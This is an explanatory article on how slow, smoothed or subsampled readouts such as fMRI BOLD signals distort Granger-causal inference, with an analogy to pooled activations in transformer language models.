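# Slow Readouts and Fast Causes: What fMRI Shows About Inferring Causal Structure From Pooled Activations in AI Models

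## What does it mean to infer causes from a slow readout?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is a noninvasive way to study brain activity. A scanner records a series of images of the brain while a person rests or performs a task, and researchers infer from changes between the images when and where neurons were active. They also use the images to study which brain regions influence others. This is harder because fMRI measures changes in the blood that take seconds, while neurons affect one another within milliseconds.

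Research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, faces a related difficulty. These models compute millions of internal numbers for every page of text, and researchers often average them before drawing a graph of which parts of the model drive which. The fMRI signal and the averaged numbers are both readouts, recorded quantities from which researchers infer activity that the recording does not show directly. Researchers can judge a causal graph based on a readout only if they know how the readout relates to the underlying activity.

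### The blood signal

Most fMRI measures the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Hemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, weakens the scanner's signal after giving up its oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, fresh blood flows in and supplies more oxygen than the tissue consumes. The concentration of oxygen-poor hemoglobin falls, so the signal rises, as Lindquist explains in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (2008).

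The hemodynamic response function (HRF) is the time course of the BOLD signal after a brief burst of neural activity. In Lindquist's account, the signal starts to rise about 2 seconds after the neural activity begins and peaks 5 to 8 seconds after that activity peaks. It then falls below its starting level for roughly 10 seconds, a phase called the undershoot. Measured values vary with the stimulus and the part of the brain. For control subjects who saw half a second of visual stimulation, *Assessment of Small Vessel Function Using 7T MRI* reports an average onset of 1.73 seconds, a peak at 4.31 seconds and a width of 4.00 seconds at half the peak's height. In *Development of BOLD signal hemodynamic responses in the human brain*, the median time to peak in adults after one second of passive hand movement was 5.38 seconds, and individuals ranged from 4.5 to 9 seconds.

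Signals travel between neurons in milliseconds. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, used data from 780 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. Doctors stimulated one site with a short electrical pulse and recorded the response at others, and the researchers fitted a model of the connection to each response. In patients older than 15, the median delay along the nerve fibers between two cortical regions was 10.2 milliseconds, and only 16% of delays exceeded 20 milliseconds. A signal could cross between regions about 400 times, counting only travel along the fibers, before the BOLD response to the first crossing peaked.

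The delay in the BOLD signal hampers causal inference mainly because it differs between brain regions. A uniform delay of four or five seconds would do little harm, since it would shift every region's signal by the same amount. *Characterization of the blood oxygen level dependent hemodynamic response function* (Kim, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports faster responses in structures deep in the brain than in the visual cortex, and no significant undershoot in those deep structures. *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing* (Bailes, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lag varies across the brain by up to several seconds, far more than most neural timing differences that researchers want to detect. An early BOLD response in a region may therefore reflect early neural activity or merely blood vessels that respond quickly.

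Timing can even shift within one region. Thompson, Engel and Olman (2014), in *Larger neural responses produce BOLD signals that begin earlier in time*, showed people checkerboards of low and high contrast and measured the response in the primary visual cortex. With 15.5 seconds of rest between stimuli, the response began almost a second earlier for each additional 1% of BOLD signal. With only about a second between stimuli, the relationship was not reliable.

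Researchers also disagree about whether a stronger fMRI signal always means more brain activity. TUM's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) announced research by Samira Epp, Valentin Riedl and colleagues in which, in around 40% of cases, a stronger signal accompanied reduced brain activity, as inferred from oxygen consumption. Critics dispute the figure because estimates of oxygen consumption are noisy and, in most of the brain areas in question, vary too much from person to person to show whether consumption rose or fell. For now, the usual interpretation of a positive BOLD response as increased activity still holds, but there is more doubt about how to interpret negative responses.

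### From neural activity to a recorded series

The standard description of the readout is a short equation. Let x be the neural activity in a region, h the HRF and y the signal:

y = h * x + noise

The star stands for convolution, which means that each burst of activity sets off its own copy of the HRF and the copies add up. Written out for successive moments t, the equation becomes

yₜ = h₀xₜ + h₁xₜ₋₁ + h₂xₜ₋₂ + … + noiseₜ

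so each value of the signal is a weighted sum of present and past activity, with the HRF supplying the weights. *Semiparametric detection of significant activation for brain fMRI* (2008) uses a version with the experimenter's stimulus in place of x and a slowly drifting baseline as an extra term. The noise there comes partly from breathing and heartbeat and partly from random thermal currents in the body and the scanner. Thompson's finding about onsets is a reminder that the equation is an approximation, because under strict convolution a stronger burst would give a taller curve with identical timing.

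The scanner samples y at intervals, imaging the brain slice by slice, and Lindquist puts the time for a typical full volume at about 2 seconds. The repetition time (TR), the interval between successive measurements of the same place, usually ranges from 0.7 to 3.0 seconds, according to Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019) in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*. Newer protocols can take up to ten measurements a second, but with much more noise, and Thompson and colleagues reached a TR of 250 milliseconds by imaging only four slices. Shortening the TR does not make the blood response itself any faster.

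People often use "low temporal resolution" to describe three separate operations. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of present and past values, as the HRF does. Subsampling keeps only every k-th value. Temporal averaging replaces each block of k consecutive values with its mean. To see how differently these operations behave, suppose region A fires a single pulse of size 8 at the third of eight moments, and region B repeats it one moment later.

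| Operation | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 |
| Smoothing (weights ½, ¼, ¼) | 0 0 4 2 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 4 2 2 0 0 |
| Subsampling (every fourth value) | 0 0 | 8 0 |
| Temporal averaging (blocks of four) | 2 0 | 2 0 |

Smoothing blurs both pulses and leaves A one step ahead. Subsampling happens to miss A's pulse and catch B's. Temporal averaging makes the two series identical, leaving only contemporaneous dependence, in which A and B vary together within the same interval. We can't tell from the averaged values which came first. Temporal averaging is a special case of the other two operations combined. It smooths with equal weights over k values and then keeps every k-th result.

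An fMRI recording is roughly a smoothed and then subsampled version of neural activity. The blood response smooths the signal, and the scanner then takes something like a snapshot. In Thompson's experiments, reading out one image took 16.6 milliseconds of each 250. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, generated artificial fMRI data in the same way, convolving simulated neural signals with an HRF, discarding most of the values and adding noise. The distinction between smoothing and subsampling matters because they may cause different problems. Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function*, treat the shape of the HRF and slow sampling as separate threats to causal inference.

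fMRI also averages over space. The scanner divides the brain into boxes called voxels, each containing a large population of neurons. Lindquist gives their typical size as about 3 by 3 by 5 millimeters. Researchers then usually average many voxels into a "region of interest". Bielczyk and colleagues warn that a region with badly drawn borders mixes unrelated signals, and that in simulations this impaired every existing method of causal inference for fMRI.

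### Connectivity, prediction and influence

Neuroscientists use "connectivity" for two things. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two units. Two regions that both respond to a flashing light will show it even if no signal passes between them. Effective connectivity is the influence that one unit exerts on another, which researchers can estimate only by assuming a model of how activity spreads. The best-known method for doing this in fMRI is dynamic causal modelling, which fits such a model together with a model of the blood response.

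Granger causality lies between the two in spirit, and its name has caused a good deal of confusion. The economist Clive Granger turned an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener into a practical test: A "Granger-causes" B if the past of A improves the prediction of B beyond what B's own past provides. The test compares two regressions. One predicts B from its own last p values:

Bₜ = c₁Bₜ₋₁ + … + cₚBₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

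The other adds the last p values of A:

Bₜ = c′₁Bₜ₋₁ + … + c′ₚBₜ₋ₚ + d₁Aₜ₋₁ + … + dₚAₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here e and u are the prediction errors. Granger causality from A to B is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

F(A→B) = ln [ var(e) / var(u) ]

If the past of A adds nothing, the two variances are equal and F is zero. If it cuts the error variance from 1.25 to 1, F is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Swapping A and B generally gives a different F, so the measure has a direction, unlike a correlation. Bielczyk and colleagues note that p is usually 1 in fMRI, so the test uses only a lag of one TR. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) extended the measure from single variables to groups of variables.

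Fitting the two regressions separately can give biased, unstable estimates of F, because a series that follows a simple regression jointly with a second series may not follow one by itself. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, recommend fitting only the larger regression and deriving the smaller one from it mathematically. Smoothing, subsampling and measurement noise can each make the larger regression fit poorly too, and for such data they recommend a more flexible class of models.

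Even a perfect estimate of F measures only prediction, not what would happen if someone intervened to set or change a variable inside the system. Suppose a hidden region Z drives A after one step and B after two. The past of A then predicts B because Z's influence reaches A first, yet stimulating A would leave B unchanged. Cekic (2018) makes the general point that a predictive relation need not be truly causal.

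The gap remains even when there is no hidden region and A really does influence B. Suppose B at each moment equals half of A's previous value plus noise of variance 1, and A varies randomly with variance 1. Then F is 0.22. If A's variance is only 0.01 during the recording, F falls to 0.0025, although raising A by one unit would still raise B by half a unit. Now suppose A's variance is 1 again, and B also carries over 90% of its own value from each moment to the next. A one-unit increase in A at a single moment now produces ten times as much activity in B, summed over time, but F is still 0.22.

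Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon raised this kind of objection in 2017, arguing that a measure that does not reflect the receiver's own dynamics cannot explain the effects neuroscientists care about. Barnett and colleagues accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. In their view, Granger causality is a form of directed functional connectivity that describes the directed flow of information between parts of a system, and researchers who want mechanisms should use methods built for that purpose. This defense is sound as far as the definition goes, but it also means that researchers cannot predict from an arrow in a Granger graph alone what would happen if they stimulated the region at its tail.

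Researchers don't all use the term "effective connectivity" in the same way. Bielczyk and colleagues include Granger causality when researchers first try to undo the hemodynamic response function (HRF) and then apply the test to the estimated neural activity. The test then concerns the neurons more directly, but it still measures only prediction.

### Inside a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass these tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it.

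Two kinds of component make the updates. Attention heads move information between positions. At the 50th token, for example, a head assigns weights to the first 50 tokens and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Small feed-forward networks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

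An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 residual-stream activations, or about 131 million numbers. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can record all of them exactly.

Nobody can make sense of 131 million numbers by looking at them, so researchers condense them. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a statement is false. The simplest probes multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. A probe that works well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, so its success is closer to functional connectivity than to effective connectivity. Pooling combines activations, or probe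 scores, from several tokens, layers or components into one value or vector, for example by taking the mean over all the tokens of a document.

A language model computes its activations in a known order. The output of layer 10 at the 50th token can depend on the output of layer 9 at tokens 1 to 50, but not on anything from layer 11 or token 51. Late layers can influence early ones only through the text the model writes. The top layer determines which token is likely to come next, and the early layers process that token at the following position. A neuroscientist with two BOLD series has to infer the direction of influence from the data, whereas for two activations in a single pass through the model, the architecture rules out at least one direction. Researchers still have to find out which of the many permitted links matter for a particular text.

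### Missed, false and reversed links

A readout can hide a real link. In the toy table, subsampling removed region A's pulse, so no statistical method could connect B's activity to A's column of zeros. Pooling can nearly do the same. If only one token in 1,000 carries the relevant signal, that token has a thousandth of the weight in the document's mean.

A readout can also make two things look causally linked when they aren't. Bielczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which Granger analysis of fMRI data mostly identified major arteries and veins as the brain's causal hubs, probably because blood pulses through different vessels at slightly different times. In a language model, the averaged activations of two components may rise and fall together across documents only because both vary with the topic.

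Finally, the inferred direction can be backwards. Suppose region A drives region B with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and A's HRF peaks after 5 seconds but B's after 4. B's BOLD signal then peaks 990 milliseconds before A's, so anyone who assumes the region that peaks first is the cause will conclude that B drives A. Bielczyk and colleagues describe this reversal as the worst case for Granger analysis of fMRI. How often reversals occur in fMRI depends on the test. Granger causality compares predictions, and a signal that peaks early doesn't necessarily help predict one that peaks late. In an AI model, averaging each layer over a whole reply discards the token positions, which are needed to separate the influence of early layers on late ones from the influence of late layers on early ones through the generated text.

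## Does smoothing by itself hide or invent causal links?

A Granger test may get the direction of influence right even when the driven region's BOLD signal peaks first. Under certain conditions, smoothing has no effect on Granger causality, even if the HRF differs between regions. Barnett and Seth (2011) introduced this result to neuroscience in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, following work by the econometrician John Geweke in 1982.

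### Why smoothing can be harmless

Engineers call an operation like the HRF's weighted sum a filter. Let a be the readout of region A and b the readout of region B, each with its own filter:

aₜ = g₀Aₜ + g₁Aₜ₋₁ + g₂Aₜ₋₂ + …

bₜ = h₀Bₜ + h₁Bₜ₋₁ + h₂Bₜ₋₂ + …

If there is no noise, the scanner keeps every value, and we can work out each region's past activity exactly from its past readouts, then the past readouts contain the same information as the past neural activity.

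When we predict bₜ, the next value of b, we already know every term in the sum except h₀Bₜ. Our error is therefore h₀ times our error in predicting Bₜ, whether or not we also use the past of A. Both error variances in the formula for F are multiplied by h₀², which cancels when we divide one by the other. So F is the same for the readouts as for the neurons, including when it is zero. This holds even if g and h differ.

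*Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (Barnett and Seth, 2016) proves the result for predictions one step ahead. Over longer horizons the size of F can change, so Novelli and colleagues rely only on the weaker claim that F stays zero if it was zero to begin with.

The argument depends on being able to rebuild the original signal's past from the filtered signal, which is possible if the filter is "minimum-phase". This means that the filter and its inverse are both stable and causal. "Causal" here means only that a filter uses no future values, and "stable" means that a bounded input always produces a bounded output.

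The filter yₜ = xₜ + ½xₜ₋₁ meets the condition. Rearranging it gives xₜ = yₜ − ½xₜ₋₁, so we can recover x one value at a time. If we start with a wrong guess, the error halves at every step and soon becomes negligible. Swapping the weights gives yₜ = ½xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which fails the condition because the older value outweighs the newer one. The inverse becomes xₜ = 2yₜ − 2xₜ₋₁, so an initial error doubles at every step and is 1,024 times as large after ten steps.

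The smoothing weights in the earlier toy table (½, ¼, ¼) pass the test. Their inverse, xₜ = 2yₜ − ½xₜ₋₁ − ½xₜ₋₂, turns the smoothed values 4, 2, 2 back into the original pulse of 8, 0, 0. A running mean of two values is borderline because an initial error neither grows nor shrinks when it is inverted.

When a readout is purely delayed, it does not yet contain the latest activity, and a Granger test can get the direction of a causal link wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2018) gives an example. One region varies at random and drives another after two steps, but the driver's readout arrives three steps late, so the effect appears one step before the readout of its cause. The driven region's past then helps to predict the driver's readout, but the past of the driver's readout does not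 help to predict the driven region. A Granger test therefore finds a single link, from the driven region to the driver.

*State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (Solo, 2015) proves that delaying both series equally leaves Granger causality unchanged. But if two series are correlated only at the same moment, delaying one by a single step creates a false link from the undelayed series to the delayed one.

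A Granger test can still work when HRFs peak at different times, because an HRF that peaks late need not contain a pure delay. If the blood starts to respond at once, however weakly, the newest measurement already contains a trace of the newest activity, which we could extract if there were no noise. With noise, the trace may be far too faint to use.

The result also requires each readout to draw only on its own region. Barnett and Seth claimed in 2011 that invariance holds under any invertible filter, but Anderson and colleagues produced a counterexample. If regions A and B are independent, but the readout of B combines B's own activity with half of A's previous value, the combined filter is invertible, yet A's past predicts B's readout. Blood carries signals between places in much this way, and *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* reports Granger links running from arteries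 to large veins.

### Does the blood response meet the condition?

Researchers have disagreed about whether the HRF is minimum-phase. Novelli and colleagues addressed the question using the transfer function, which describes how a filter responds to inputs of different frequencies and growth rates. For the biophysical models they studied, this function is a ratio of two polynomials. The filter's zeros are the values that make the numerator zero, and its poles are the values that make the denominator zero. In continuous time, the filter is minimum-phase if every zero and pole has a negative real part.

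They began with a 2007 model by Klaas Stephan and colleagues, the default in the brain-imaging software SPM12. It follows four quantities: a signal that widens the vessels, blood flow, the volume of blood in the veins, and the amount of oxygen-poor hemoglobin there. The equations are nonlinear, so Novelli and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation around the resting state. All four poles of the resulting transfer function have negative real parts. It has one zero, at

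s = −(3.67 + 2.51ε) / [τ(1.67ε − 2.11)]

where τ is the average time that blood takes to pass through the tissue and ε is the ratio of the signal from inside the blood vessels to the signal from outside them. The zero is negative only if ε is large enough, and Novelli and colleagues put the threshold at 1.27. They consider such values physiologically plausible. But the standard prior, the value that researchers assume before fitting the model to data, is 1. With ε and τ both at 1, the zero is at about +14, and the model fails.

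This failure is less serious if all regions share it. For slow signals, a zero at +14 acts much like an extra delay of 0.14 seconds, and a shared delay cancels out. But if ε were above the threshold in some regions and below it in others, their delays would differ by many times the roughly 10 milliseconds a signal takes to travel between cortical regions.

Other models meet the minimum-phase condition more easily. In a 2015 model by Martin Havlicek and colleagues, the vessels at first resist swelling, and the condition holds if ε or τ is large enough. A 2014 model by Kevin Aquino and colleagues is minimum-phase for all parameter values. The "canonical" HRF in SPM12, a difference of two smooth humps, is also minimum-phase at its default settings and at all the other settings that Novelli and colleagues tried.

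The settings that fail are those that produce an initial dip, a brief fall in the BOLD signal before the main rise. The simple filter yₜ = −½xₜ + xₜ₋₁ illustrates the problem. It responds to a pulse with a small negative value, then a large positive one. Its inverse is xₜ = 2xₜ₋₁ − 2yₜ, so any error in the estimate of xₜ₋₁ doubles at the next step. After years of debate, it is still unresolved whether the initial dip is real.

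Solo got a less favorable result for a canonical HRF for the motor cortex. One of its zeros was on the wrong side, even though the curve has no initial dip. The two results differ partly because Solo worked in discrete time. The same HRF has no zero with a positive real part in continuous time, so sampling seems to cause the failure. Every fMRI analysis uses discrete data, so passing in continuous time is less reassuring than it first appears.

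### Simulated recordings

Simulations support the theory, within limits. Barnett and Seth (2016) cite a 2013 study by Seth and colleagues that combined detailed models of spiking neurons with realistic models of the blood response. Granger tests on the simulated BOLD signals were robust to a wide variety of changes in the HRF, including in its time to peak. The tests could still give wrong results when those changes were combined with severe subsampling, excessive measurement noise or both, conditions that Seth and colleagues described as typical of fMRI at the time.

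Wen and colleagues asked a more modest question: whether the Granger value computed from fMRI rises as the neural influence grows stronger. In their simulations, the fMRI value increased steadily with the neural one after convolution with the HRF, and the relationship was still detectable at realistic sampling rates and noise levels. Differences in HRF timing made it harder to detect, but correcting for them restored much of what was lost. The result is useful for comparing the same link in patients and healthy people, or in two tasks. It is less useful for determining whether a link exists at all, because a false link can have a positive value in both groups.

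### How noise creates a false reverse link

Measurement noise does more than make estimates less certain. It can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

Suppose A varies slowly, keeping 90% of its value from each moment to the next and adding a random change of variance 1. B copies A's previous value, with added noise of variance 1:

Aₜ = 0.9Aₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Bₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If we record A and B exactly, F is 0.91 from A to B and zero from B to A. It is zero from B to A because A's latest value already contains all the past information that helps predict its next value, while B contains only an older and less accurate copy of A.

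If we add measurement noise of variance 4 to the recording of A, a little less than the variance of A itself, we no longer know exactly what A was doing. B gives us a second, independent reading of A's recent past, so combining the two recordings gives a better estimate of that past than either alone. Because A changes slowly, a better estimate of its past also improves the prediction of its future. The best prediction of A's next recorded value from its own recorded past has an error variance of 6.12. Adding the past of B lowers this to 5.85, so the noise has created a false link from B to A, with an F of 0.05. It has also reduced F for the real link from 0.91 to 0.19.

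Anderson and colleagues prove that noise on the driver almost always creates a false reverse link, whereas noise on the driven series alone cannot. The exceptions they give are two fully independent series, which stay unlinked however much noise we add, and a white-noise driver with added white noise. White noise is independent from one moment to the next, so the past doesn't help predict such a driver's next value, and a better estimate of the past doesn't help either.

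That second exception rarely helps in fMRI, because the HRF gives the BOLD signal a memory of many seconds even if the neurons behind it have none. A minimum-phase HRF and white measurement noise on a memoryless driver can create false links together, although neither does so alone.

The size of the false link depends on how much noise there is and how slowly the driver varies. Anderson and colleagues show that when the noise is small, the gain in prediction shrinks at least as fast as the square of the noise variance, so halving the variance cuts the gain to about a quarter or less. In their worked example, where the driver's memory lasts a single step, the false link has an F of only about 0.002, against 0.27 for the real one. Slow signals like BOLD are closer to the example with A and B above.

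Noise also prevents researchers from simply undoing the HRF. Smoothing weakens fast fluctuations, so reversing it amplifies them, along with any noise at the same frequencies. *A blind deconvolution approach to recover effective connectivity brain networks* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses a Wiener filter, which suppresses frequencies where noise dominates. The result approximates the neural signal but loses whatever the filter suppresses. Researchers can also include the noise in the statistical model. In simulations in *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI*, a method that did this generally outperformed standard Granger analysis in high noise.

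### Short recordings and too few lags

The theory assumes access to the whole past of each series. Real analyses use a fixed number of lags, often just one in fMRI, and smoothing makes that restriction harmful.

In a simple example, A varies at random with variance 1, and B copies A's previous value with added noise of variance 1. Both are smoothed with the minimum-phase filter yₜ = xₜ + 0.9xₜ₋₁, and there is no measurement noise. F is 0.69 from A to B and zero from B to A when computed from the whole past, the same as before smoothing. When only one lag is used, F is 0.56 from A to B and 0.05 from B to A.

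The false link appears because the last value of A's readout mixes A's latest activity with its earlier activity. Earlier readouts would let us separate the two, but the regression leaves them out. B's readout contains a copy of A's older activity, so the regression uses B's readout instead. Even an F of 0.05 can be statistically significant. A ten-minute scan with a TR of 2 seconds gives 300 measurements, and the usual test multiplies F by that number. The false link scores about 14, while the threshold for significance at the 5% level with one lag is 3.84.

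Adding lags removes the false link but leaves less data for estimating each coefficient. In the inverse of this filter, the weight on a value k steps back is 0.9 to the power k, which first falls below 1% at 44 steps. A regression with 44 lags of both series has 88 coefficients to estimate from 300 measurements, which makes real links hard to detect.

Barnett and colleagues recommend state-space models, which are more flexible and largely avoid this trade-off. These models describe the data through a few hidden variables that carry information forward, so they can represent a long memory with few coefficients. But they do not remove the false link that noise creates. If we apply the test to the noisy recordings themselves, that link is a real feature of the data, and a better estimate will only measure it more accurately.

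### When the response isn't linear

Solo's theorem covers only linear models, and Novelli and colleagues tested only linear approximations of the HRF. The real response is not quite linear, as Thompson's finding about onsets showed.

Nonlinearity can cause two problems. If the blood response levels off, so that strong and very strong activity produce the same signal, nobody can recover the difference from the readout. If the response bends without levelling off, the signal still contains the information, but a linear regression may miss it. The simulations by Seth and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they used realistic models of the blood response and Granger tests still worked across a wide range of HRFs. A linear approximation works best when activity stays close to its resting level, so the theory is probably a better guide to small fluctuations at rest than to strong responses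 during a task.

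## What does slow sampling do to links faster than the sampling interval?

The results on smoothing assume that the scanner records every value, but it skips most of them. If neural activity changes in steps of 50 milliseconds, a scanner with a TR of 2 seconds records one step in 40. Activity in the other 39 steps can affect the data only by influencing later steps that are recorded.

### Keeping every k-th value

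Suppose that the activity of each region depends on the activity of all regions one step earlier, plus a random input:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here xₜ lists the activity of every region at step t. Because A now stands for a matrix, the regions in this section are called X, Y and Z. The entries of A are the weights of each region's influence on itself and on every other region. The inputs in eₜ are independent across regions and steps.

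If we record only every second step, we never see xₜ₋₁. By the same equation, however, xₜ₋₁ equals Axₜ₋₂ + eₜ₋₁, and substituting this gives

xₜ = A²xₜ₋₂ + Aeₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Repeating the substitution until we reach the last recorded step gives the general result, which appears in Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*:

xₜ = Aᵏxₜ₋ₖ + (eₜ + Aeₜ₋₁ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹eₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

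A regression on the recorded values therefore estimates Aᵏ instead of A, and everything in the brackets becomes prediction error. An input that reaches one region between two measurements has often spread to others by the second, so the errors of different regions are correlated even though the original inputs were not.

### A fast link at five sampling intervals

Let X drive Y with a weight of 0.4. Each region also keeps 80% of its own activity from one 50-millisecond step to the next, and all inputs have variance 1:

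Xₜ = 0.8Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Yₜ = 0.8Yₜ₋₁ + 0.4Xₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Over two steps, X can affect Y by two routes. X can act on Y in the first step, with 80% of the effect persisting in Y through the second, or 80% of X's activity can persist through the first step and act on Y in the second. Each route contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the total weight from X to Y is 0.64. Over k steps there are k such routes, and the weight is 0.4k × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹. The weight rises at first because the number of routes grows, then falls because activity in both regions halves about every 155 milliseconds.

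| Sampling interval | Steps (k) | Lagged coefficient, X to Y | Granger causality, X to Y | Correlation between the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 200 ms | 4 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 1 s | 20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.51 |
| 2 s | 40 | 0.003 | 0.000002 | 0.51 |

The lagged coefficient differs from the Granger value, F. Between 50 and 200 milliseconds the coefficient doubles, but F rises only from 0.27 to 0.32, because Y is harder to predict further ahead and the error variance more than triples. Unlike F, the coefficient also depends on the units of X and Y.

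In the test described earlier, F multiplied by the number of measurements has to exceed 3.84. With a sampling interval of half a second, this takes about 25 seconds of recording. With an interval of 1 second it takes about 20 minutes, and with an interval of 2 seconds it takes more than 50 days.

X and Y remain dependent, with a same-time correlation of 0.51 at every sampling interval, because skipping some values doesn't change the rest. At 50 milliseconds, we can attribute this correlation to the earlier influence of X on Y. At 2 seconds, almost all of it is contemporaneous, and because correlation is symmetric, it doesn't show which variable influences the other. The tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) treats apparent same-time causation as a frequent sign that the sampling rate was too low.

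### Feedback can keep a link visible

The example is unusually pessimistic because it has no connection from Y back to X. *Decoding Task-Specific Cognitive States with Slow, Directed Functional Networks* criticizes a widely cited simulation study for the same reason. That study used feedforward networks with a neural timescale of 50 milliseconds and concluded that Granger tests on fMRI data do not reliably find functional connections. Feedback can let regions keep one another active for seconds, whereas no pattern of activity in a feedforward network lasts longer than the activity of its slowest region.

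If Y also drives X in the example, with a weight of only 0.09, the lagged coefficient from X to Y at 2 seconds rises from 0.003 to 0.70. F rises from 0.000002 to 0.027, and a scan of about five minutes would be enough to reach the threshold.

The relative strengths of the two links are much less reliable. At a sampling interval of 50 milliseconds, F is 0.27 from X to Y and 0.02 from Y to X, so the influence is mostly one-way. At 2 seconds, the values are 0.027 and 0.017, so the influence looks nearly equal in both directions.

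Solo calculated several distortions of this kind exactly. In one system, the Granger values were 2.94 in one direction and 0.02 in the other, but they became 0.37 and 0.31 when Solo kept only every tenth sample. In another, two nearly equal values of 1.05 and 0.93 became 2.01 and 0.77 when Solo kept every third sample. Solo designed a procedure for generating such cases, so they show that large distortions can occur in simple systems but not how often they occur in brains. Solo's conclusion that Granger analysis of fMRI cannot identify driving relationships between neurons is well supported for fast, one-way links. It is too strong for networks with slow feedback, although even there a researcher would have little reason to trust the relative sizes of the two values.

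### Indirect links that look direct

We can add a third region, Z, so that X drives Y and Y drives Z, each with a weight of 0.4, but X has no direct connection to Z. If we record every second step, the signal can travel from X through Y to Z between two measurements, so the weight from X to Z in A² is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Including Y in the regression doesn't remove this weight, because the regression uses Y's value at the start of the interval, before the signal from X reaches Y.

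The false link can be larger than the real ones. With a sampling interval of 1 second, the coefficient for the false link from X to Z is 0.55, while the coefficient for the real link from X to Y is 0.12.

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule that does not depend on the weights or on linearity. If the recording keeps every kth time step, then, barring influences that exactly cancel, the slow graph has a direct link from one region to another whenever the fast graph contains a path of exactly k steps between them. A region's influence on itself counts as a step. A same-time link appears between two regions if, during the steps the recording missed, one influenced the other or a third influenced both.

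These extra links can mislead anyone who wants to intervene. If we hold Y fixed at every step, nothing we do to X can affect Z, but the slow graph of the chain suggests that we must control both X and Y to control Z. Hyttinen and colleagues describe a similar case and note that several fast graphs can produce the same slow graph, even when we know k. Some algorithms search for all the fast graphs compatible with a slow one.

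Interpolating the missing values does not solve the problem. In the benchmark from *Directed Brain--Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026), placing signals on a coarse time grid turned an indirect path into a direct edge, and interpolating between samples, or holding the last one, reversed some edges. The problem also extends beyond Granger tests. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that both classical and recent causal discovery methods are sensitive to the sampling rate.

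### False reverse links

Slow sampling can also create a false link from Y to X when only X drives Y. This does not happen in the original two-region example because Y has no path back to X, so the weight from Y to X is zero in every power of A. Barnett and Seth point out that the continuous-time version of such a system avoids the false link for the same reason. Both results depend on recording every region and on each region's next value depending only on values at the current step.

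If a region's memory is longer than one step, the protection disappears. Solo's analysis focuses on inputs that reach two regions at the same moment. Suppose the readout of X gives its latest three inputs the weights 1, 1 and ½, and Y receives each input in the same step as X, mixed with an equal amount of independent noise. Neither region influences the other. We could work out every past input exactly from a complete recording of X, so the past of Y would not help to predict X. If we keep only every second value, we can no longer do this, and the past of Y provides some of the missing information, so F from Y to X rises from 0 to 0.02.

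Subsampling can create a false link even when the inputs to the two regions are uncorrelated, although a theorem in Solo's paper says it cannot. The theorem's claim holds in the two-region example but not in general. In a simple counterexample, X varies at random and Y copies it one step later, with a negligible amount of independent noise. If we smooth both with the weights 1, 1 and ½, which form a minimum-phase filter, and keep every second value, F is 0.76 from X to Y and 0.06 from Y to X. The false link from Y to X arises, like the one that measurement noise produces, because Y's readout is a second source of information about X's past. Here, the readout contains values of X that the sampling skipped.

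Neither smoothing nor subsampling creates this false link alone. With only smoothing, F from Y to X stays at zero. With only subsampling, no link appears in either direction, because Y copies each recorded value of X during a step that the scanner doesn't record.

An fMRI recording combines the two operations, so a false reverse link is possible even if Novelli and colleagues are right that realistic HRFs are minimum-phase. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* used simulations to test a method that models the blood response and the noise explicitly, and found that it could still estimate an influence in the opposite direction when the data were downsampled.

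The counterexample also shows that smoothing can help: it spreads each event over several steps, so a slow scanner can record part of an event it would otherwise have missed. This fits the simulated BOLD data in *RnR* (2025), where sampling every second often lost little information but sampling every two or three seconds caused significant inaccuracies.

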